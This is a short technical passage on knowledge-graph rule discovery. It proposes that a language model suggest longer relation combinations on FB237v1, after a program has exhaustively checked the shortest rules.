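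This resembles GnnXemplar's loop, except that a proof replaces the score on sample nodes. The language model would be most useful where there are too many rules to check one by one, as on FB237v1. It could suggest combinations of three or four relations that belong together. It would be less useful for finding faults, because it is unlikely to suggest a nonsensical rule, such as one that implies a state is a film genre. A program should therefore check all the shortest rules, including the empty one, before the language model proposes longer ones.
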